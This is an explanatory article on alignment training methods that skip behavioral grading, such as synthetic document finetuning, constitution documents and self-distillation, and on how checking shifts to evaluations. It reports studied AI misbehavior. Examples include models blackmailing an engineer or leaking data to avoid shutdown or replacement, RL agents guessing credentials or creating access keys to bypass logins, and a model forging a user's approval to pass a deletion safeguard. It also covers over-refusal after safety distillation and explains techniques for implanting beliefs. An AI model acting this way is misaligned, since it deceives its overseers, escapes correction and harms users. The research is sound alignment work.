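# Alignment training that does not grade behavior: where the checking moves and what it costs

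## What is skipped when training does not grade behavior?

In alignment training, developers try to make a language model behave as they want, such as by helping users, telling the truth, refusing dangerous requests and accepting human oversight. In the established method, a person, another model or a program grades the model's responses, and training makes highly graded responses more likely. Newer methods change the model without grading its behavior. Some train it on documents that state beliefs or principles. Others train it to imitate the answers it gives when its prompt contains written principles. Several of these methods have done well in tests, and they can save developers much of the work of collecting grades. But grading also requires examining what the model does, so methods that skip it lose that check.

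### Stages and checkpoints

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Afterwards it can continue almost any document but has no settled way of answering a question. Some developers then add midtraining, a stage on document-style text before chat or task training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses this stage for documents about how a model should behave, and shows the model example conversations only afterwards. Those conversations are part of supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses or takes its own actions, and training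 makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. After the model is released, customers start using it in ways the developer did not anticipate.

During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. A test result applies to the specific checkpoint tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives results for the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. The two models share one set of weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic also tested earlier snapshots throughout post-training, which covers everything after pretraining.

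### One graded update

Direct behavioral supervision is training in which a person, a model or a program grades the outputs of the model being trained, and the grade determines how that model is updated. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes one version in enough detail to follow a single training step.

For example, a user might ask for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The model in training writes two responses. Response A names an app for the job, and response B declines and explains that this would invade the neighbor's privacy. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both responses and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. It must answer A or B, and the probabilities it assigns to the two letters become the label. If it assigns 0.2 to A and 0.6 to B, these are rescaled to 0.25 and 0.75 so that they sum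 to one. A third model, the preference model, learns from many such labels to score any single response. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 comparisons made by people for helpfulness. In the RL stage, the model answers prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and each update changes the weights to make answers like B more probable and answers like A less probable.

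Grading behavior during training steers the model and gives the developer a record of what the model did, since the model has to produce a response before anything can score it.

The record of graded episodes, each one attempt at a task, can be useful even where the grade is wrong. Anthropic trained its model by RL on tasks in simulated computer desktops, and a small fraction of the training mix opened on a login screen without supplying a password. The rewards in those tasks favored guessing common credentials such as "admin / admin123" or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys to get around the login. Staff who read episodes noticed this relatively early in the run. They then audited every environment in the computer-use mix and found that around half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. The company removed those environments from future runs until it could improve them.

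Scores alone would also have missed most attempts at cheating. Anthropic ran automated classifiers over sampled training episodes and estimated that cheating earned a reward in about 0.06 percent of episodes in a large family of coding tasks. On the tasks that the new model shared with other recent Claude models, the classifiers flagged an attempt in roughly a fifth of the new model's episodes. A failed attempt earns nothing and so leaves little trace in the reward. It does appear in the transcript, but a developer that stores millions of episodes without reviewing them won't find it.

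### Three ways to train without a grade

Indirect alignment training is meant to change a model's behavior without grading that model's outputs. It comes in three families, which developers often combine.

Belief implantation aims to change a model's behavior by changing what it treats as true. The usual technique, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains the model on generated texts that treat a chosen claim as true, so that it comes to act as if it believed the claim. The texts need not demonstrate the behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that only discuss a tendency of Claude to reward hack, or earn a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. They found that such training could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking, though they present the work as preliminary. With belief implantation,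 a developer inspects the texts before training and the model's answers about the claim afterwards, but neither check establishes how the model will behave. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold implanted beliefs and found that SDF often, but not always, produces a genuine belief. A developer therefore cannot tell from the documents alone whether the model has adopted the belief.

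Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra text, such as principles, in its prompt. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a written safety policy as the extra text. A strong model generates requests that would violate the policy, the student answers them without seeing the policy, and training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. Nobody has to write ideal answers, rank responses or define a reward for safety.

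This training is arguably graded, since the teacher scores the student's own text token by token, and *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes those scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. But the scores measure likeness to the teacher. The update does not check whether the teacher's own answer was acceptable, so if the teacher misreads the policy, the student can match it perfectly and be wrong in the same way. There is some evidence for this worry in the experiments in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation*, where the student's outputs collapsed and pressure toward safety also affected how expressively the model wrote. The researchers traced the fault to the teacher with the constitution in its prompt. Someone therefore has to check the teacher, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that constructing and evaluating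 a useful one still takes resources. Wu and colleagues measured the student's safety with benchmarks after training. For a model with seven billion weights, the average unsafe score on four of them fell from 31.5 to 7.0, while its score on a test for needless refusals, where higher is better, fell from 94.4 to 88.8.

The third family trains on a constitution, or model spec, which is a developer's written account of how its model should behave and why. In the main public example, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had language models generate both documents that discuss Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably, then trained on these much as one trains on ordinary text. The method is SDF with principles in place of a fact. To see what the model had learned, they tested its recall of the constitution, asked it open-ended questions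 about its values, and placed it in staged scenarios where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. With a large and well-constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

That is a big effect for texts that are not about blackmail. Still, Kutasov and colleagues write that their techniques "are not a replacement for good RL training", and Anthropic's production recipe combines constitutional documents, SFT on careful answers to hard questions, and a varied set of RL environments. A company that trains this way has a graded record of the RL stage, but no record of what the document stage did to the model unless it tests the checkpoint that stage produces.

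### "Constitutional" methods that do grade

The word "constitution" causes some confusion here, because the best-known method with that name did supervise behavior. Constitutional AI, as Bai and colleagues introduced it in 2022, has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt that invites harm, criticizes its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. It repeats this several times, drawing at random from 16 principles, and a pretrained model then learns to reproduce the rewritten answers. This stage uses no score, so whether it grades behavior is debatable. The second stage clearly does. As in the wifi example, a model compares pairs of responses against a principle, and its judgments become the reward, replacing people's judgments of harm.

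Training that grades behavior also produces responses that researchers can read. By reading them, Bai and colleagues noticed that models trained for too long became overly harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Training on documents about a constitution does not by itself produce responses in which researchers could notice such habits.

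*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify because it labels responses "chosen" or "rejected" without comparing their quality. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each personality they want a model to have. A teacher model answers a set of questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the student answers the same questions without it. Training then favors the teacher's answers, which are always labeled "chosen", over the student's, which are always labeled "rejected", even if a student's answer is better. Afterwards the student generates 12,000 transcripts in which it reflects on its own character or converses with itself, and trains on those. Calling a model's training "constitutional" therefore doesn't establish whether its behavior was graded, since a constitution can be a teacher's prompt or the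 subject of training documents as well as a grader's instructions.

### Where the checks can go instead

The verification burden is all the work needed to justify a stated level of confidence in how a model will behave. Not grading behavior during training does not obviously reduce this work, since the required confidence stays the same. But it changes where the work can happen. Developers can check the training text, the model's stated beliefs, its behavior after training, and its use after release.

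Before training, developers can check the documents and catch any that misstate a principle or contradict one another. After training, they can ask the model what it believes, but its answers can depend on the wording of the question. Kutasov and colleagues got different results from "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which they take as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character.

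When training does not grade behavior, the closest substitute is to test behavior afterward. A honeypot evaluation is a staged scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, like the blackmail test. A situation is out-of-distribution if it is unlike those that appeared in training. A held-out evaluation is a test whose scenarios nobody used to design or select the training. This distinction matters because when Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on dilemmas similar to their honeypots, the model misbehaved less often in the honeypots but did no better on held-out measures. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, makes results harder to interpret because it may change what the model does. It can also affect the record from training. Anthropic found that by the end of RL its model reasoned about a grader in around 5 percent of episodes in alignment-related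 environments.

These tests can be large. The automated audit in the same report ran about 4,100 sessions, in which one model probed another in simulated scenarios and a judge model scored the results. Real-world use still reveals behavior that staged scenarios do not. While monitoring its internal traffic, Anthropic found a case in which a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. Such cases of working around restrictions made up less than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored.

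Evaluation debt is checking that a developer has postponed while later decisions already rely on its result. The idea comes from *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), which is about scientists working with AI, not model training, but the same reasoning applies. In their account, delay alone creates no debt; the debt begins when someone uses an unexamined result in a later claim or decision. A developer that trains a model on documents about honesty and leaves the checkpoint unused for a month has no evaluation debt. It incurs debt if it starts RL from that checkpoint on the assumption that the model is now honest, or gives the model access to customers' files. The model may well turn out to be honest, since Celik and Al-Hashimi say that debt does not imply an error, only that the grounds for relying on the result are incomplete.

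## How does training on documents change what a model does?

A model training on documents predicts text it didn't write and answers no questions, but its later answers still change. Researchers have studied this most closely with false facts, because a model that starts to rely on a false fact almost certainly got it from the new documents. Slocum and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, then asked it for things like code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. Across 24 false facts, the models usually acted on them unless they were absurd.

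### From a claim to a training set

Synthetic document finetuning starts with a description of a world in which the claim is true, which Slocum and colleagues call a universe context. This description is several paragraphs long and covers the background to the claim, the reasons to accept it and what follows from it. A single sentence would leave too much open. For example, if the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, documents may differ on whether the length of a year on Earth changes, unless the description specifies it.

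A language model then writes the documents. It lists kinds of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and comes up with specific ideas for each. For the cake claim, these might include a safety manual for a commercial bakery or a lesson plan for apprentice bakers. The model writes a full document for each idea, criticizes it and revises it. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision strengthened the implanted belief, while a second had no effect or slightly weakened it. They typically used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost around $80 per fact to generate.

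Models trained on synthetic documents alone tend to bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. In one example, a model that had learned false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentions the drug when a user asks what to consider before a career in healthcare policy. To counter this, researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages before training and put the same short tag at the top of every synthetic document. The web pages keep the model training on text about other subjects, and the model can learn to predict the fact after the tag and not everywhere else.

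The training task is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. For a document made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which adds up how improbable the model found each token, given the tokens before it. The sum leaves out the tag. Suppose that after the words "preheat the oven to" the model at first gives "450" a probability of 0.02. That token adds 3.9 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the same token adds only 0.7.

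The document supplies every token in this calculation, so the model writes nothing, whereas in the wifi example it had to write a response before a grader could score it. A falling loss shows that the model predicts the documents better, but not what it will tell someone who wants to bake a cake.

### Which features of the documents matter

To find out what makes documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with low-quality ones that contradicted the universe context in places, were vague about the claim, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise the set several times, each time focusing on a different feature. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

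The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered. Training instilled belief in the claims equally well whether the documents attributed them to well-known institutions, invented ones, or nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had generated them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text did about as well as models trained on varied documents when asked about the fact directly. But the models trained on varied documents did much better on tasks that needed the fact only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. A developer who asked only direct questions would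 conclude that both sets of documents had worked.

Slocum and colleagues opened every training document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the most absurd of the false facts. The models could recognize such documents as untrustworthy when asked to judge them, but learned from them anyway. Changing the format did block the learning. The researchers trained a model on chats that included an instruction to pretend the false facts were true, and it no longer held the beliefs once they removed the instruction. They suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

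On this evidence, implausible details and dubious sources in training documents have little influence on what the model learns, though a reviewer would probably look for them. Contradictions and vague wording deserve more attention.

But realism could matter more with stronger models. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests that models with high situational awareness, or a good grasp of their own circumstances, could recognize the documents as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them. Slocum and colleagues found no sign of this. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model they mostly used, rated many of the documents as highly synthetic and still absorbed their claims. Models absorbed the claims even when they had first been trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique. But Llama 3.3, from 2024, is far weaker than the best current models, and the essay, which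 is openly speculative, is about models that are better at noticing fabricated documents.

### From facts to principles

A fact about cakes is easier to specify than a way of behaving, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether documents can implant values. Li and colleagues try to do this with model spec midtraining. The example conversations used in supervised finetuning usually fit several different principles, so a model can learn to reproduce the conversations without learning the intended principle. Before finetuning the model on conversations, they therefore train it on documents that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it.

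Li and colleagues illustrate this with cheese. Suppose a developer wants a model to value affordability, but has only conversations in which an assistant states its taste in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote two specs, one that explains the preferences by affordability and one by attachment to American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model that had only been pretrained, each on documents about one of the specs, and then finetuned both on the same cheese conversations.

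The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items when the researchers asked about art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed weaker versions of these tendencies.

There is a duller explanation for part of this, which is that documents full of pro-American values make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. To separate the two, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

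(T with documents and cheese − T with cheese alone) − (T with documents alone − T with neither),

where T is the strength of the trait, such as pro-American sentiment. A result above zero means that the documents have more effect when the model also gets the cheese conversations, which is what the method promises. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama scored 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability. Another open model, Mistral Nemo, did the reverse, with 0.01 and 0.20.

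Baines and colleagues call these effects small and inconsistent. Their replication is approximate because they lacked some of the original data and scoring code, and they trained each model once, while Li and colleagues trained four times. Still, documents that determine what one model learns from ambiguous examples may not do so for another.

### Documents and agentic misbehavior

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In their test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking proprietary information or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each example conversation was one question and one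 answer, so nothing in them resembled the test.

The table gives the share of test runs in which the models misbehaved. The "reported" figures come from Li and colleagues, and the "re-measured" ones from Baines and colleagues, who tested the models that Li and colleagues released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
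| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with written reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Li and colleagues write that neither stage alone came close to the combination. This is clearly true of Qwen2.5-32B, which still misbehaved in nearly half the runs after training on conversations alone. On Qwen3-32B, the conversations produced most of the improvement, and adding the documents lowered the misbehavior rate only from 14 to 11 percent in the re-measured figures. Baines and colleagues also trained their own versions with both stages and got rates of 6 percent for Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3. The main result holds up, but how much the documents add depends heavily on the model.

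The effect also depends on what the documents contain. Li and colleagues got better results from specs that explained their rules or spelled them out in detail than from bare rules. Baines and colleagues looked at a different feature, whether the documents show anyone following the rules. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages under a charter with seven clauses. The documents covered all seven clauses, but the finetuning examples covered only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B, both open models.

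The researchers then replaced the documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses with the same amount of text that only described the clauses. The gain shrank in both models. Some of what looks like learning from principles is therefore learning from examples written as prose instead of as conversations. Anyone who checks such documents is still checking behavior, but it is the behavior of fictional clerks rather than the model's.

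### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic's use of documents is based on a guess about why its older models blackmailed people in tests. Kutasov and colleagues think safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a staged scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

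Kutasov and colleagues gave a pretrained model the constitution and had it write fiction about AIs that live up to it. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios, yet training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehavior in the tests. A later set of about 12,000 stories focused more on what the characters think and feel, such as how they handle self-criticism or stay calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

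Most of the remaining documents imitate ordinary web text. Claude lists a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast skeptical of AI. It then drafts documents for each subtype. The instructions call for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, and forbid invented facts about the wider world. They also require any words attributed to Claude to fit the constitution completely, because the model could otherwise learn that it behaves badly.

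Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent of tests, which is still far from safe. The model then had only a generic round of chat training, so the documents account for most of the drop. In a related series of experiments, the rate kept falling as the researchers added text, up to 350 million tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues also asked whether the document format matters. They turned each document into a chat by having Claude write a question that the document would answer, then trained separate models on the two versions. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers attribute this to models learning facts from documents during pretraining and learning from chats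 mainly how to use those facts. Chats full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

Slocum and colleagues found that chats implanted false facts less well than documents when finetuning trained the model to predict only the assistant's side, as it normally does. When the model also learned to predict the user's side, chats did just as well. Part of the advantage of documents may therefore come from how developers usually train on chats.

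OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on documents. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same amount of text about misbehaving AIs. A control copy got neither. All three were then trained in reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on text about well-behaved AIs scored best, the control came second, and the copy trained on text about misbehaving AIs scored worst. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents scored about the same on most tests, and the one trained on text about misbehaving AIs did better on one benchmark. When the models worked as agents, there was no significant difference on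 average between any of the copies.

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the contrast with Anthropic, whose largest sets were of similar size. The content differed more, since OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AIs in general, while Anthropic's documents described the principles of the model being trained. OpenAI also left out the example conversations that follow the documents in Li and colleagues' method, and those conversations may be essential. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) adapted the method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that the chat stage was effective at instilling traits, even in situations unlike the training data.

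### What gets inspected, and when

| Stage | What gets inspected | Who or what inspects it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the spec or world description | Its content and wording | The developer's staff |
| Generating documents | Agreement with the spec, errors, duplicates | Language models and simple programs |
| Training on documents | How well the model predicts them | The training program |
| Choosing example conversations | Whether the answers follow the spec | Usually a language model |
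| RL, if there is any | What the model itself does | A grader |
| Testing the finished model | What the model itself does | Evaluators |

People read little of the text once generation starts. At 250 words a minute, one person would take about 15,000 hours to read 300 million tokens. At Anthropic, a fresh copy of Claude compares each draft with the constitution and rewrites it, and a further step scores the results and filters out weak ones. Baines and colleagues used a judge model to check each document against five questions, such as whether it stated the rule correctly and whether any worked example reached the right answer. Simple programs removed near-duplicates and documents that copied the rule word for word.

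These checks can all miss a misreading of the spec if one family of models writes, revises and scores the documents. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem when they selected example conversations for dilemmas similar to their blackmail test. Selecting by the scores of Anthropic's own preference model worked worse than checking that the assistant had behaved well. They believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations. Generated documents can also have simpler faults. A developer commenting on Apollo Research's *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* found that many broke off mid-sentence after 200 to 300 words because of an output-format setting.

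*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline with documents, example answers and RL, in which a judge grades the model's own behavior only during RL. Before that stage, a filter checks the example answers against the constitution. But gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote those answers with the constitution in its prompt, so they don't show how the model in training would answer without the constitution.

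Reading the training text more carefully would not close this gap. In the cheese experiments of Baines and colleagues, all six models trained on the same documents and conversations. A reviewer could have approved every word without knowing that Llama would connect cheese with America and Mistral Nemo would connect it with affordability.

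## How does a model learn from its own prompted answers?

A model often behaves better when its prompt contains written principles, but the improvement disappears when they are removed. Self-distillation tries to make the improvement last by training the model to answer without the principles as it would have answered with them. Most current forms of self-distillation have the model answer thousands of requests, unlike training on documents, in which it writes nothing. A developer could read those answers, but the training does not require anyone to do so.

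### From context distillation to self-distillation

*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) traces the idea to context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021. They improved a model's behavior with a prompt, then trained the model to produce the same probabilities without it. The trained model did as well as the prompted one and left more room for the user's text, which mattered when models could only take in short inputs. In 2022, Snell and colleagues extended the method to prompts with instructions, worked examples and space for intermediate reasoning. In both cases, the prompted model, or teacher, stayed fixed, and the student was trained only to match it.

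Newer versions differ in who writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A student that trains only on a teacher's text gets no practice continuing from its own sentences, including its bad ones. Wu and colleagues chose on-policy self-distillation for this reason.

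Developers can add a check on whether the teacher is right. Dilkes and colleagues give a model strategy hints for mathematics problems, then train the unprompted model only on the hinted answers that reached the correct result. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, this improved accuracy on new problems by 5 percent relative to a standard form of RL, though a larger model did not benefit. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, but no such solution exists for a reply to a distressed user, and alignment versions of the method usually omit the check.

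### The loss for one token

On-policy self-distillation usually minimizes a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ Σᵥ Pₜ(v) log( Pₜ(v) / Qₜ(v) ) ].

θ stands for the student's weights. The student receives a request x and writes an answer y. At position t in that answer, Pₜ(v) is the probability the student gives to token v, based on x and the tokens it has already written. Qₜ(v) is the probability the teacher gives to v, based on the same text plus the written principles c. The inner sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, the outer sum covers every position t, and E is the average over requests and the student's answers.

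Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the answer can only begin with "Sure" or "Sorry". The student gives these 0.6 and 0.4. With the principles in its prompt, the same model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss at this position is

0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If an update moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.03.

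Suppose the model does not connect the principles with wifi, so the teacher also gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6. Both ratios are then 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is 0. The loss would also be 0 if student and teacher both gave "Sure" a probability of 0.99 and agreed on every word of the instructions that followed. Self-distillation therefore cannot correct a fault that the teacher shares. Where the student was right and the teacher is wrong, training makes the student worse. A grader can miss the same fault, but it at least has to compare the answer with a principle.

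The order of P and Q in the formula also matters. With two possible tokens, if the student gives one a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the loss is 2.09 nats. If these probabilities are swapped, the loss is 0.86 nats. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the student more heavily for producing text the teacher is unlikely to produce than for leaving out text the teacher might produce. Wu and colleagues wanted this because they cared more about ruling out unsafe answers than about keeping every acceptable one.

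### Open Character Training

Open Character Training becomes self-training only in its second stage. In the first, Maiya and colleagues prompted GLM 4.5 Air, a large open model, with a constitution and used it as the teacher for three smaller models from other families. They trained eleven personas, including a humorous one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one.

Each student then writes 12,000 transcripts for its own training. Of these, 10,000 are answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 are conversations with itself. The researchers use them to add details about the character that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model with a nonchalant persona said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The student trains on the transcripts without any score, so a quirk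 from the first stage can become training data for the second.

To test the result, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and to answer in that style without naming it. A judge model then inferred the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 judgments to rank about 150 traits by how strongly a model preferred them. The rankings of the three models had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after, so the same constitution gave different models similar characters. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also served as the teacher. If its standard for supportiveness was skewed, it could have taught the models that standard and then judged their answers by it.

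An anonymous audit, *Side Effects of Character Training*, used a wider group of judges, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to test the Qwen models that Maiya and colleagues released. The judges compared answers to moral dilemmas against each of the eleven constitutions. Training on a constitution raised a model's score for that constitution by an average of 156 Elo points. But training on any constitution except the one for goodness lowered the score for goodness. The sarcastic model gained 140 points for misalignment, more than the model trained to be malicious, which gained 115.

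When the auditors put the sarcasm constitution in the original model's prompt instead, the link with misalignment did not appear. A developer who tested only the prompted model would have missed it. The audit covers only one small model, and the auditors doubt that malicious models are reliable judges, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the pattern.

### Distilling risk aversion

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a frozen copy of the student as its teacher. They want AI agents to prefer modest, reliable gains to long shots, because people could then afford to pay a misaligned agent to cooperate instead of rebelling. They define the right amount of caution by the utility function

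u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is an amount in dollars. For an agent with this utility, a coin flip for $100 is worth

−100 log(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5) ≈ $38.

It should therefore take a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip, but a 75 percent chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. The formula gives each choice a correct answer, which is rare for a character trait and makes the result easier to check.

The constitution describes the trait in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The student responds without the constitution to 960 open-ended prompts on subjects like personal finance and charity. The frozen copy, which is given the constitution, supplies the target probabilities, and 500 updates reduce the reverse KL between the student's probabilities and those targets. The researchers kept choices between two options with numerical probabilities out of the training prompts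 because the main test uses that format.

The experiments covered twelve versions of the constitution on two Gemma and two Qwen models. All four models followed the constitution well when it was in the prompt. After training, the Gemma students came close to their prompted teachers on average, while the Qwen students improved much less. Gemma barely changed over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so an early test would have made the method look ineffective.

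Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the test, for instance by replacing percentages with words like "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. The best Qwen students chose correctly in 90 and 95 percent of these cases on average, better than their own prompted teachers. Models trained on worked answers to the original test chose correctly in 46 to 57 percent. The 90 and 95 percent figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from the best of twelve students. With Gemma, training on worked answers did as well or better.

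The constitution warned against timidity, but the larger Gemma student was still too cautious on every question near the point where a correctly calibrated agent would be indifferent. All four models also became more inclined to take a small reward now over a larger one later, which the researchers were not trying to teach. The researchers needed separate tests to find these effects.

### When principles make the teacher too cautious

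Some failures start with the teacher. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation with a safety constitution to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. Its score on one safety benchmark rose from 68.6 to 99.5, but judge models rated it less helpful than the original, a loss the safety benchmark alone would not have revealed. When they compared its answers with the original model's, its win rate for helpfulness was 25 percent, where 50 would mean no change.

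The researchers then sampled 16 answers to each of 50 questions and found that the answers had become shorter and more alike. For example, when asked about training elephants for the circus, the original model described the methods and explained why experts condemn them, while the trained model said it couldn't help and added a brief condemnation.

With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher gave shorter, less varied answers that looked more like refusals. Reverse KL then made this worse because it barely penalizes a student for omitting things the teacher might have written. One experiment strongly supports this diagnosis. Removing the constitution from 15 percent of the safety examples only raised the helpfulness win rate from 21.4 to 22.2 percent, while replacing the teacher raised it to 81.3 percent.

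Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. They place answers on two axes, safety and expressiveness, with a correlation ρ between them. Pushing an answer away from the unsafe region also moves it along the expressiveness axis, by an amount proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ²). This explains the collapse only if ρ is negative, so that answers become less expressive as they become safer. The experiment with the replaced teacher is therefore better evidence than the derivation.

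To fix this, they finetune the teacher before distillation begins. Some of the data is the original model's own answers to ordinary questions, with the constitution added to the prompt, so the teacher learns to keep its usual style. For safety questions, larger models write the answers, and a judge model selects those that are both safer and more effective. The original model then rewrites the selected answers in its own style. With this teacher, the student's win rate rose to 77.8 percent for safety and 81.3 percent for helpfulness. A second version adds a reward model that scores the student's answers, which is direct behavioral supervision.

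The repair is sensitive to how long the teacher trains. When the teacher made five passes through the data instead of two, the student's safety win rate fell from 77.8 to 55.7 percent. The overtrained teacher's answers were still fairly long and varied, so simple statistics on them would not have revealed the problem.

People can also disagree about which answer is better. In one example, a user asks whether an object in a picture could promote drug use. The original model correctly replies that it shows the anarchy symbol, which is political. The repaired model says that it can't tell whether the object is a drug, and lists emergency numbers. Wen and colleagues present the second answer as much better, but many users would prefer the first.

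### When the teacher's guidance comes too late

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In on-policy training, the teacher has to continue from whatever the student has written. If the student has written several hundred tokens planning a break-in, a teacher told to refuse may continue the plan instead.

To measure this, the researchers had the student write the first part of a response to a harmful request and the teacher finish it. A safety classifier then judged the whole response. The share of safe responses, which they call the teacher rescue rate, fell steeply as the student's part grew longer. Beyond a certain length, the student is learning from a teacher that can no longer return to refusing the request.

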